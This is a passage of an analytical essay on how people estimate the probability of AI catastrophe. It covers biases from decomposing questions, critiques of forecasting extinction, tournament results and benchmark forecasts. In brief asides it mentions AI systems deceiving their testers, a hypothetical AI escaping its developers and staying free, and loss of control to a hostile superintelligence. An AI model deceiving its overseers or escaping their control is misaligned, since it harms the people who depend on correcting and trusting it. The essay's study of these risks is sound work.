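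The evidence on electric power, at least, is moving towards a higher estimate. Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their consumption to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the rise. AI's share of the rise equals the output of about 43 one-gigawatt power plants running continuously. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that doing a tenth of the world's work with AI might take between 30 and 3,000 such plants, if chips became a hundred times as efficient as in 2023. Developers could also choose to delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company was postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks, though six weeks matters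 little against a 2043 deadline.

None of this establishes new values for the ten steps, but it suggests they could rise together. If a reader treats the first two steps as certain, the product rises from 0.4% to 1.7%. Raising the cost step from 16% to 80% brings it to 8%. If faster progress also leaves less time for derailment, the last five steps might have a joint probability of 90%, compared with 38% in the original. The total is then 20%, fifty times the published estimate, without any change to the estimates for robots or chip production. Nearly all of the increase comes from one change of opinion, that AI is progressing faster than it seemed in 2023.

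### Experiments on splitting and leaving out

Psychologists have studied how splitting affects people's judgments since the 1970s. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram attributed 8% of failures to "all other problems".

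Other people saw a diagram with three of the named branches missing. The probability of those causes should have moved into "all other problems", raising it to 47%, but participants gave it 14%. With the other three branches missing, the figure should have been 61%, but participants gave 23%. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing. Apparently, neither group thought much about causes the diagram left out. The users of an AI scenario tree know far less about AI catastrophes than mechanics know about cars, so a catch-all branch labelled "something else" is unlikely to make up for an important route that the tree leaves out.

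In the same study, a branch seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two branches. Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a theory of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to various causes. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category said 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate was 32% as a single category and 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. Tversky and Koehler call splitting a category in this way unpacking. Mentioning specific ways something could happen reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes those possibilities more vivid.

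Unpacking had no consistent effect on the students' accuracy. About 92% of American deaths at the time were natural, so it moved their estimate for natural deaths closer to the truth and their estimate for unnatural deaths further away.

Splitting an AI catastrophe into steps that must all happen therefore tends to distort the estimate downward, while splitting it into alternative ways it could happen tends to distort it upward. If unpacking inflated P(doom) as much as it inflated the students' answers, a person who would say 10% outright would reach about 13% to 17% by adding up separate figures for rogue AI, misuse, war and so on. Someone who wants to frighten or calm an audience can do so without saying anything false, by choosing how to split the outcome.

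In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that the probabilities people assign to a set of exclusive cases depend on how many cases the person who drew the diagram chose to list. They call this partition dependence. People seem to start by giving each case an equal share and then adjust too little. The effect appeared in five studies, with both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities, still showed it.

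Suppose someone believes catastrophe has a 5% chance, but her stated estimates give 80% weight to that belief and 20% to an equal split among the options offered. Given two options, catastrophe and no catastrophe, she says 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. Given one kind of catastrophe and four kinds of safe future, she says 8%. Given five kinds of catastrophe and one safe future, her estimates for the catastrophes add up to about 21%. The weights are invented, but the direction of the shift follows from Fox and Clemen's findings.

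Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who later ran the Good Judgment Project, tried scenario exercises on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts worked through detailed stories about how the future of a country such as Canada might unfold, then gave probabilities. The stories made many futures seem more likely at once, so the experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was stronger in foxes, his term for experts who draw on many ideas, than in hedgehogs, who interpret everything through one big idea. Foxes were otherwise the better forecasters, but they could see how almost any story might come true. This is a problem for scenario planning, which appeals to open-minded people like them.

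### When splitting improves an estimate

These studies show that splitting changes answers. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong examined when splitting makes answers more accurate. They looked at checkable quantities, which people either guess directly or estimate by multiplying several parts. For example, people could estimate how many cigarettes a country smokes in a year by multiplying its population, the share who smoke and the number each smoker smokes in a year.

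In a reanalysis of two earlier studies, splitting an estimate into steps improved accuracy on nine problems where the true value was very large and people were very unsure of it, but did not help on six others. In follow-up experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates across ten problems. Splitting again improved accuracy for extreme and uncertain quantities, but often reduced it for the rest.

Whether splitting an estimate into parts makes it more accurate depends partly on whether the errors in the parts are related. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and each of three parts by a factor of two. If the errors are unrelated, some will tend to cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of only about 3.3. If all three errors run in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of eight, which is only slightly better than the direct guess. With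 more parts, the product can be worse than the direct guess. A forecaster who assigns 50% to each of six steps whose true conditional probability is 75% gets 1.6% when the answer is 18%. That estimate is too low by a factor of more than eleven, although each step is off by a factor of only 1.5.

Splitting helped people estimate uncertain and extreme quantities in experiments where they knew some of the parts much better than the whole. Most of us have a fair idea of how many people live in our country, for example, even if we have never thought about its cigarette consumption. A probability of catastrophe is also uncertain and may be extreme, but only some steps in AI trees are easier to estimate than the whole. An engineer can say useful things about how fast chip factories and power stations get built, and a single guess about 2043 would waste that knowledge. For the disempowerment step,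 however, the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers ranged from 0.5% to 95%, which is nearly as wide as a probability can go, so isolating it gave them no better basis for an estimate than they had for the question as a whole.

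## Do the numbers rest on anything?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI have no sound basis. They say a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic: counting similar past cases, calculating from a theory they both accept, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. For extinction from AI, they argue, there are no similar cases and no accepted theory, and judgement doesn't help because it has to draw on one or the other. They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts, but they think governments shouldn't act on them.

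### No reference class

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are a reference class, the past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is. The insurer has to decide whether to group drivers by city, age or type of car, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which is good enough for selling insurance. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. In 2015, someone asking whether Greece would leave the euro could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it,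 and that most of the uncertainty is about those questions.

The choice of reference class can determine the estimate before anybody looks at AI. Counting past inventions gives a risk near zero, because none has wiped out humanity. The risk is near 100% if the class is the other human species that once shared the planet with ours, since all of them are extinct. Calling the number a degree of belief doesn't avoid this choice. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that someone stating a degree of belief also has to decide what kind of event they are considering before they can say how likely it is.

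Scott Alexander answers this sort of objection in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He says that people without a good reference class still know quite a lot. Most technologies don't destroy the world, so an estimate of the chance that AI will should start low. AI seems more dangerous than most technologies, so the estimate should then go up. He thinks a percentage is the clearest way to express the result.

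Alexander adds that someone with no knowledge should say 50%, which is less convincing. Saying 50% makes sense for a coin that may be biased to either side, because nothing favours heads over tails. "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't" are not interchangeable like that. An equally ignorant person who listed extinction, collapse and survival as three options could give each of them a third. So the estimate has to come from the comparisons with other technologies, and Alexander has no rule for weighing those, which means two sensible people could follow his advice and end up at 0.1% and 20%.

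### No theory to calculate from

Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid destroying civilisation even though nobody has seen it happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which they use to work out how often larger ones should happen. They then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate roughly how big an impact would darken the skies for long enough to ruin the world's farming. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only because the system is purely physical. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on governments. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a brain performs to predict when machines will match it, but that doesn't help anyone estimate the chance of losing control of the machines.

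Cosmos Institute compares AI with Covid. Early in the pandemic, epidemiologists fed data on hospital admissions into models that predicted deaths, and could check the predictions against actual deaths. AI researchers can measure how often a system deceives its testers in a laboratory, but they have no tested model that turns this measurement into a probability of extinction.

Having a lot of data doesn't always help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will wipe out humanity in the next fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this very seriously. The pattern holds for attacks with up to a few thousand deaths, and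 the calculation assumes that it continues to tolls millions of times higher. If, beyond the observed range, attacks become rarer with size even slightly faster than the pattern predicts, the true probability could be a thousand times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that any model might be wrong and no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong, so a forecaster who allows for this has to guess. That is true, but even asteroid estimates involve guesses. As titotal points out, nobody has data on whether people would manage to deflect an asteroid. If a guess anywhere in the calculation made the result useless, governments would have no usable estimates of any large risk. AI estimates contain far more guesswork than asteroid estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how much guesswork makes an estimate useless.

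### Trusting the forecaster

If a forecaster can't explain her number, she can still point to her record. Alexander's example is Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. When Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that a president will face impeachment, he says, the number has several useful properties:

- it comes from a well-calibrated team;
- markets and other good forecasters tend to arrive at similar numbers;
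- the number rises and falls with the news by amounts that most people find sensible;
- an oil trader who relies on it will do better than one who guesses.

Alexander says critics who don't want to call this a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. His own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

The 20% has few of the properties that make the 17% useful. Nobody has a calibration record on human extinction. Good forecasters disagree about it, and estimates in a large 2022 tournament differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The number may change sensibly with the news, but no trader will ever learn whether relying on it paid off. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a forecaster's excellent record on elections wouldn't make anyone believe her if she announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

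Narayanan and Kapoor, writing after Alexander, say they largely agree with him that one-off events can have probabilities, but they doubt that skill on other questions carries over to this one. Some of it probably does, since a tree about AI has branches about laws, wars and building schedules, all of which good forecasters have dealt with before. But forecasters have no experience to draw on when judging whether humans could regain control from a hostile superintelligence.

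### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's track record can't show whether she exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good except that she never goes below 1%. The second would give a one-in-a-million risk a probability ten thousand times too high. They ask how many forecasts each would have to make before the first had a 95% chance of scoring better.

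The answer depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. Narayanan and Kapoor put the number on the order of a hundred million under this rule, and at about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared penalty described earlier. Both figures are rough and leave out constant factors, which would raise the first to about two billion.

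The calculation assumes that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters disagree on only one question in a hundred, and even there the expected difference is small. Averaged over all questions, the perfect forecaster's advantage is about 0.000025 points per question, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by about half a point. The calculation also assumes that the forecasters answer different questions, so their luck is independent.

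A tester could make the comparison easier by having both forecasters answer the same questions. They would get identical scores on 99% of them, so most of the luck would cancel out.

| Questions the two forecasters answer | Forecasts needed from each (logarithmic score) |
|---|---|
| Different questions, true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | about 100 million, by Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate |
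| The same questions, true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | about 100,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,000 |

Larger exaggerations show up sooner. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. If her numbers were right, the chance of that would be only 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". But the test would require hundreds of rare disasters that are enough like extinction from AI, and nobody has such a list. The scoring argument therefore depends more on the missing reference class than it first appears.

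It also doesn't affect most branches of most trees. Carlsmith gives 40% to Alignment Difficulty. If a forecaster says 40% about events that happen 65% of the time, a rival who correctly says 65% will probably have a better score after about 40 shared questions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on tests of ability or effects on the economy, because these events are neither unique nor rare and forecasters can build a track record on them.

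Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the logarithmic score encourages inflated estimates seems mistaken. They reason that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range, because giving 0% to something that happens brings an infinite penalty. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. Her expected score is best if she reports the average, 0.37%, which is nearly four times her middle value. That average is the probability that follows from her beliefs by the partition formula, and the right one for deciding how much to spend on prevention, so reporting it doesn't inflate her estimate.

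### Reasons the public can assess

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden many people and companies to guard against a speculative danger. An official who proposes such a ban has to explain the reasons for it, and citing a forecast of 10% does not do that.

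That seems right about a bare number, but it is less damaging to a tree that comes with arguments, because a citizen can read Carlsmith's reasons for each premise and say which ones she rejects. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly call on forecasters to publish their methods and evidence. Alexander defends even the bare number as a pointer to reasons. He thinks citing the 20% estimate of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, is like citing climatologists on global warming, and anyone who wants the arguments can read them. The comparison is weakened because AI researchers agree with one another less than climatologists do.

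The principle can also count against the companies. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they never accepted, and reasonable people can reject the belief that the system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they say little about why forecasters might underestimate the risk. But governments often put the burden on the company instead, as when they expect a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it.

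Several readers of the essay noticed that its doubts about risk estimates also apply to its own conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor write about policies that restrict AI development, and claim that "not only are such policies unnecessary, they are likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). If nobody can tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about which policies would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor promise to argue the point elsewhere, and they recommend policies that make sense across many estimates, including very low ones. One reader asked whether the policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

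In *p(doom)* (2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is not especially worried about extinction, says that people who dismiss the risk because nobody can estimate it are confusing what we can know with what can happen. He thinks we should take precautions against synthetic biology killing us all, even though nobody can estimate the chance of that either. Lohn, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe. He says experts' judgement may still be the best evidence available, but that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right about the numbers, but although their argument removes one reason for officials to act, it doesn't give them a reason to think AI is safe.

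### For and against making numbers up

Some of the sharpest criticism of made-up probabilities comes from Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about AI than most. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), he discusses a talk about the Large Hadron Collider. The speaker gave at least a 1-in-1,000 chance that the papers arguing that the collider was safe were wrong, and at least a 1-in-1,000 chance that, if they were wrong, the collider would destroy the world. Multiplying these gives a risk of at least one in a million.

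Yudkowsky would have accepted the argument without the numbers. His rule is "Numbers should come from numbers", meaning that a non-numerical process should not be used to produce something that looks like a measurement. He thought the figures made shaky reasoning look authoritative. They also made it seem that one more physics paper might settle the matter, but he suspected that the speaker would have given the same figures whatever physicists had published. He would rather have debated the general rule of banning any physics experiment that nobody can prove safe.

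He admits that his position leaves him with inconsistent attitudes. He would be more alarmed by a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider, yet he doubts that he could make a million claims as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He won't adjust one attitude just to match the other, because consistent beliefs can still be inaccurate. He compares doing so to scribbling on one of two conflicting maps until they agree.

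Alexander had defended the opposite policy in a 2013 post, *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. titotal illustrates the idea with the population of Tanzania. Most people would say they don't know it, but they know it is between ten and a trillion. A rough guess brings that knowledge into the discussion. If somebody has to make a decision anyway, it may be better to guess the inputs and calculate than to guess the decision.

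titotal's reply is that Tanzania is an easy case. Common knowledge about countries keeps the guess within about five factors of ten, but the probability of extinction has no such floor. Modesty can even make the error worse. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. He says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so he is too high by a factor of 700. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* warns about what happens next, when people put made-up numbers into a model and treat the output as evidence.

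Yudkowsky's suspicion about the speaker suggests asking whoever assigned a branch's probability what finding would change it, and by how much. If nothing would, the number only expresses an attitude. Defenders of forecasting say much of its value comes from answering such questions. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in 100,000. She says she would raise it to 1% if an AI system escaped from its developers and stayed free for a month, and she gives that a 2% chance. These answers are inconsistent, because the escape alone contributes 2% × 1%, or one in 5,000, which is twenty times her total. If she had said "very unlikely", "fairly unlikely" and "then I'd worry", nobody would have noticed the problem.

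People who dislike the numbers often still compare how likely different outcomes are. LeCun says any guess is a wild one, according to Axios, but he also calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison commits him to a claim that critics can dispute, even though it includes no percentage.

### Questions that no evidence could answer

*Are we locked into P(doom)?* objects to putting probabilities on questions of definition. It separates these from claims about the present world, such as "nuclear weapons exist", and from forecasts, such as the claim that AI will surpass human ability within a decade. Its example of a definitional claim is that sufficiently capable AI will develop instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, which help with almost any other goal. The essay argues that no observation could verify such a claim.

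If "sufficiently capable" in the example means "capable enough to develop such goals", the claim is true by definition. If it means "able to do any office job", the claim is a forecast that people could check. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on the wording of each node in a tree.

It does succeed against the first split on Herrington's map, between futures where AI makes existential catastrophe more likely and futures where it doesn't. Suppose that without AI the risk over thirty years would be 3%. AI adds 2 percentage points by helping people make bioweapons, and removes 2.5 by preventing wars and natural pandemics. The risk falls to 2.5%, so AI has made catastrophe less likely, but it also causes most of the remaining danger. Herrington describes the split once as "AI-caused and not AI-caused" and elsewhere as whether AI contributes to the risk overall. The two descriptions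 put this future on opposite sides, and no discovery about AI could settle which side is right. If the team chose the overall effect, the question would be factual but very hard to answer, because it compares our world with a world without AI that nobody will ever see.

The last split on the map, about whether a dangerous AI expects the catastrophe, has a similar problem but is easier to fix. An AI might take a 5% risk of catastrophe because it thinks the likely benefits are worth it. In the ordinary sense, it doesn't expect a catastrophe. But Herrington's longer guide to the map defines "expecting" a catastrophe as being accurately aware that one's actions change its probability, so by that definition the AI does expect one.

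This can change the total. The invented user in the earlier example gave a 30% chance that the AI expects the catastrophe, and her answers added up to 11.7%. If she reads the longer definition and counts the gambling AIs as expecting the catastrophe, the 30% might become 60%. If she changes nothing else, her total rises to 15.2%, although she has learned nothing about AI. A careful user would also lower the probability of catastrophe in the enlarged case, since most gambles with a 5% risk turn out fine, and her total would not change. Once the definition is settled, researchers can look for evidence of what an AI system expects by studying how it works.

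Making a question precise enough to forecast can remove what made people interested in it. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The rules defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought exam results showed too little about AI's effect on the world to matter for policy.

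### Forecasting something people can change

The AI forecaster Katja Grace once told an audience that she put the probability of doom at 19%. Marcus admires her next remark, that many of the numbers behind it "could actually be changed by us doing different things". A forecast like hers can mean the risk if people carry on as they are, or the overall risk, allowing for the chance that they respond.

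Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 20% if governments and companies carry on as now and 4% if they make a serious effort on safety, and that the two scenarios are equally likely. Her overall probability is 12%. If someone asks for her P(doom), she might say 20% to describe the present course, 12% as a forecast, or even 4% if she assumes they will make that effort. A listener who hears 4% could conclude that no serious effort is necessary, when she gave that figure only because she expects one.

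Carlsmith lowered some of his numbers because he expects people to react to early accidents, so his 5% is an overall figure. Many other figures are published without any indication of whether they are overall.

A figure for "if nobody acts" also needs a clear meaning, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out. For asteroids, it is the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and for climate change, it is what happens if emissions continue without any policy to cut them. But AI companies work on making their systems reliable and controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. A future with no safety work is therefore unrealistic, and forecasters do better to compare two specific policies.

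A minister needs this comparison. A second researcher might also say 12%, but think the risk is the same whether or not anyone makes an effort. The two would agree on P(doom) but should give opposite advice, because the first thinks a safety programme would cut the risk by 16 percentage points and the second thinks it would be a waste of money.

Most of us can sensibly put a probability on an outcome we can influence, though some people conclude that this makes no sense. One citizen has so little effect on whether humanity survives AI that she can forecast it much as she forecasts an election she can vote in. The objection is stronger when the forecast reaches someone with real power. Suppose the first researcher's conditional figures are correct, and a regulator will order the safety programme only if the published risk is above 10%. If the researcher publishes 12%, the regulator acts and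 the risk falls to 4%. If she publishes 4%, the regulator does nothing and the risk is 20%. Any single figure she publishes will be wrong. She can avoid this by publishing both conditional figures, 20% without the programme and 4% with it, which will be right whatever the regulator decides.

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. If the head of an AI company says that rivals will almost certainly refuse to slow down, the rivals may infer that he doesn't intend to slow down either, and then they have less reason to slow down themselves.

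## How accurate and how stable have numerical AI forecasts been?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, but many other forecasts about AI can now be checked. These cover AI systems' test scores, their revenue and the number of people who use them at work. Most forecasters, including people with excellent records on other subjects, expected slower progress than occurred.

### The tournament of 2022

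The largest attempt to collect careful numerical estimates of the danger from AI ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. This was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first answered alone, then debated within their own group, and later debated in groups that mixed superforecasters with experts.

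The institute could not reward people for being right about extinction by 2100, so it used substitutes. It offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant predicts what the others will say and earns more for guessing well. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

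| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' 3% for extinction is the median of 29 people. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers, which the study called reciprocal scoring, gave lower figures. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, five people, had 0.24%. This would be a reason to favour the lower figures if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events over the century. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another, which may only show that they are a small community whose members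 talk to each other often.

The organisers had hoped that the two groups would persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because no result would ever embarrass them. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

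Participants' accounts suggest a simpler reason, that the debate wasn't very good. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought that spreading the discussion over 59 questions left too little time for the few that mattered. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* recalled slow comment threads and hastily written notes. One noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the finding that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. So the 3% may partly reflect which experts agreed to spend months on such a project.

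ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out soon afterwards. In May 2023, the institute asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to change their answers, and they mostly didn't. Metaculus forecasters, who had seen the same news, raised their combined estimate of AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% over roughly the same period.

### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results, including those for four questions on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do.

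| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
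| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, because the rapid improvement of large language models drove all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening. With a single common cause, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four figures. That is still a bad miss, but the four errors may reflect a single mistake, and they are weak evidence for ranking the two groups.

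The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI because they expected more change, but the same tendency made them less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all questions, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

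Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, and taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can therefore have a good overall record with little idea of when a trend will break, which is what someone forecasting transformative AI most needs to know.

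### How fast people thought AI would improve

Other forecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which the actual scores fell in "the far right tail" of the predictions. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

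Not every group underestimated AI progress by much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines one-year forecasts. The median forecast for FrontierMath, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the result was 20 percentage points above the median forecast. The forecasters had an advantage on FrontierMath because OpenAI had already announced a score of 24% for its o3 model.

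The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts questions about AI progress to experts, superforecasters and the public. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined it in August 2025, later checked its forecasts and several others against 18 months of events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports the following:

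| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above the average in every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
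| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, that AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His scoring is informal and he chose which forecasts to include, but he also reports his own misses. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

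The accuracy of forecasts varied by subject and was worst for mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a great open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which Todd had thought only 7% likely by the end of 2027. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Forecasts about the use of AI at work were much more accurate, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

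Todd traces his errors to two misjudgments. He gave too much weight to the possibility that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would return to its old rate. He also failed to see that, on the kind of curve benchmarks follow, going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%. If others made the same misjudgments, a long list of failed forecasts again contains only a few separate mistakes.

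The forecasts were also too confident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* (Carlini, 2025) reported that on one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and differed so much that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Even before the result was known, this showed that some respondents must have been far too sure of either fast or slow progress.

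### A model whose shape decides the answer

A forecaster who doesn't trust her intuition can build a model, but she must still choose its form. The best-known example comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with models of when AI would become a superhuman programmer.

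One model starts from "time horizons" estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. The model uses an 80% success rate and starts with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, which at first doubles every 4.5 months. It assigns roughly 40% probability to the doubling time staying the same, and roughly 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

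In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal, who works as a computational physicist, pointed out what the second curve implies. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. The sum of this endless series is finite:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So whatever its starting level, the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years. The table compares the two curves without the model's further adjustment for AI speeding up its own development.

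| Time horizon | Time needed if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Time needed if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 16 months | 14 months |
| 1 working month | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 working years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 working years | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Lifland had set the threshold for a superhuman programmer at ten years. At that threshold the curves are three years apart, but at three hours, the level AI reached in April 2026, they are only two months apart. Even very good measurements up to that point could hardly have shown which curve was right.

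Titotal reports that when a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still in 2026, with a median of 2035. Titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

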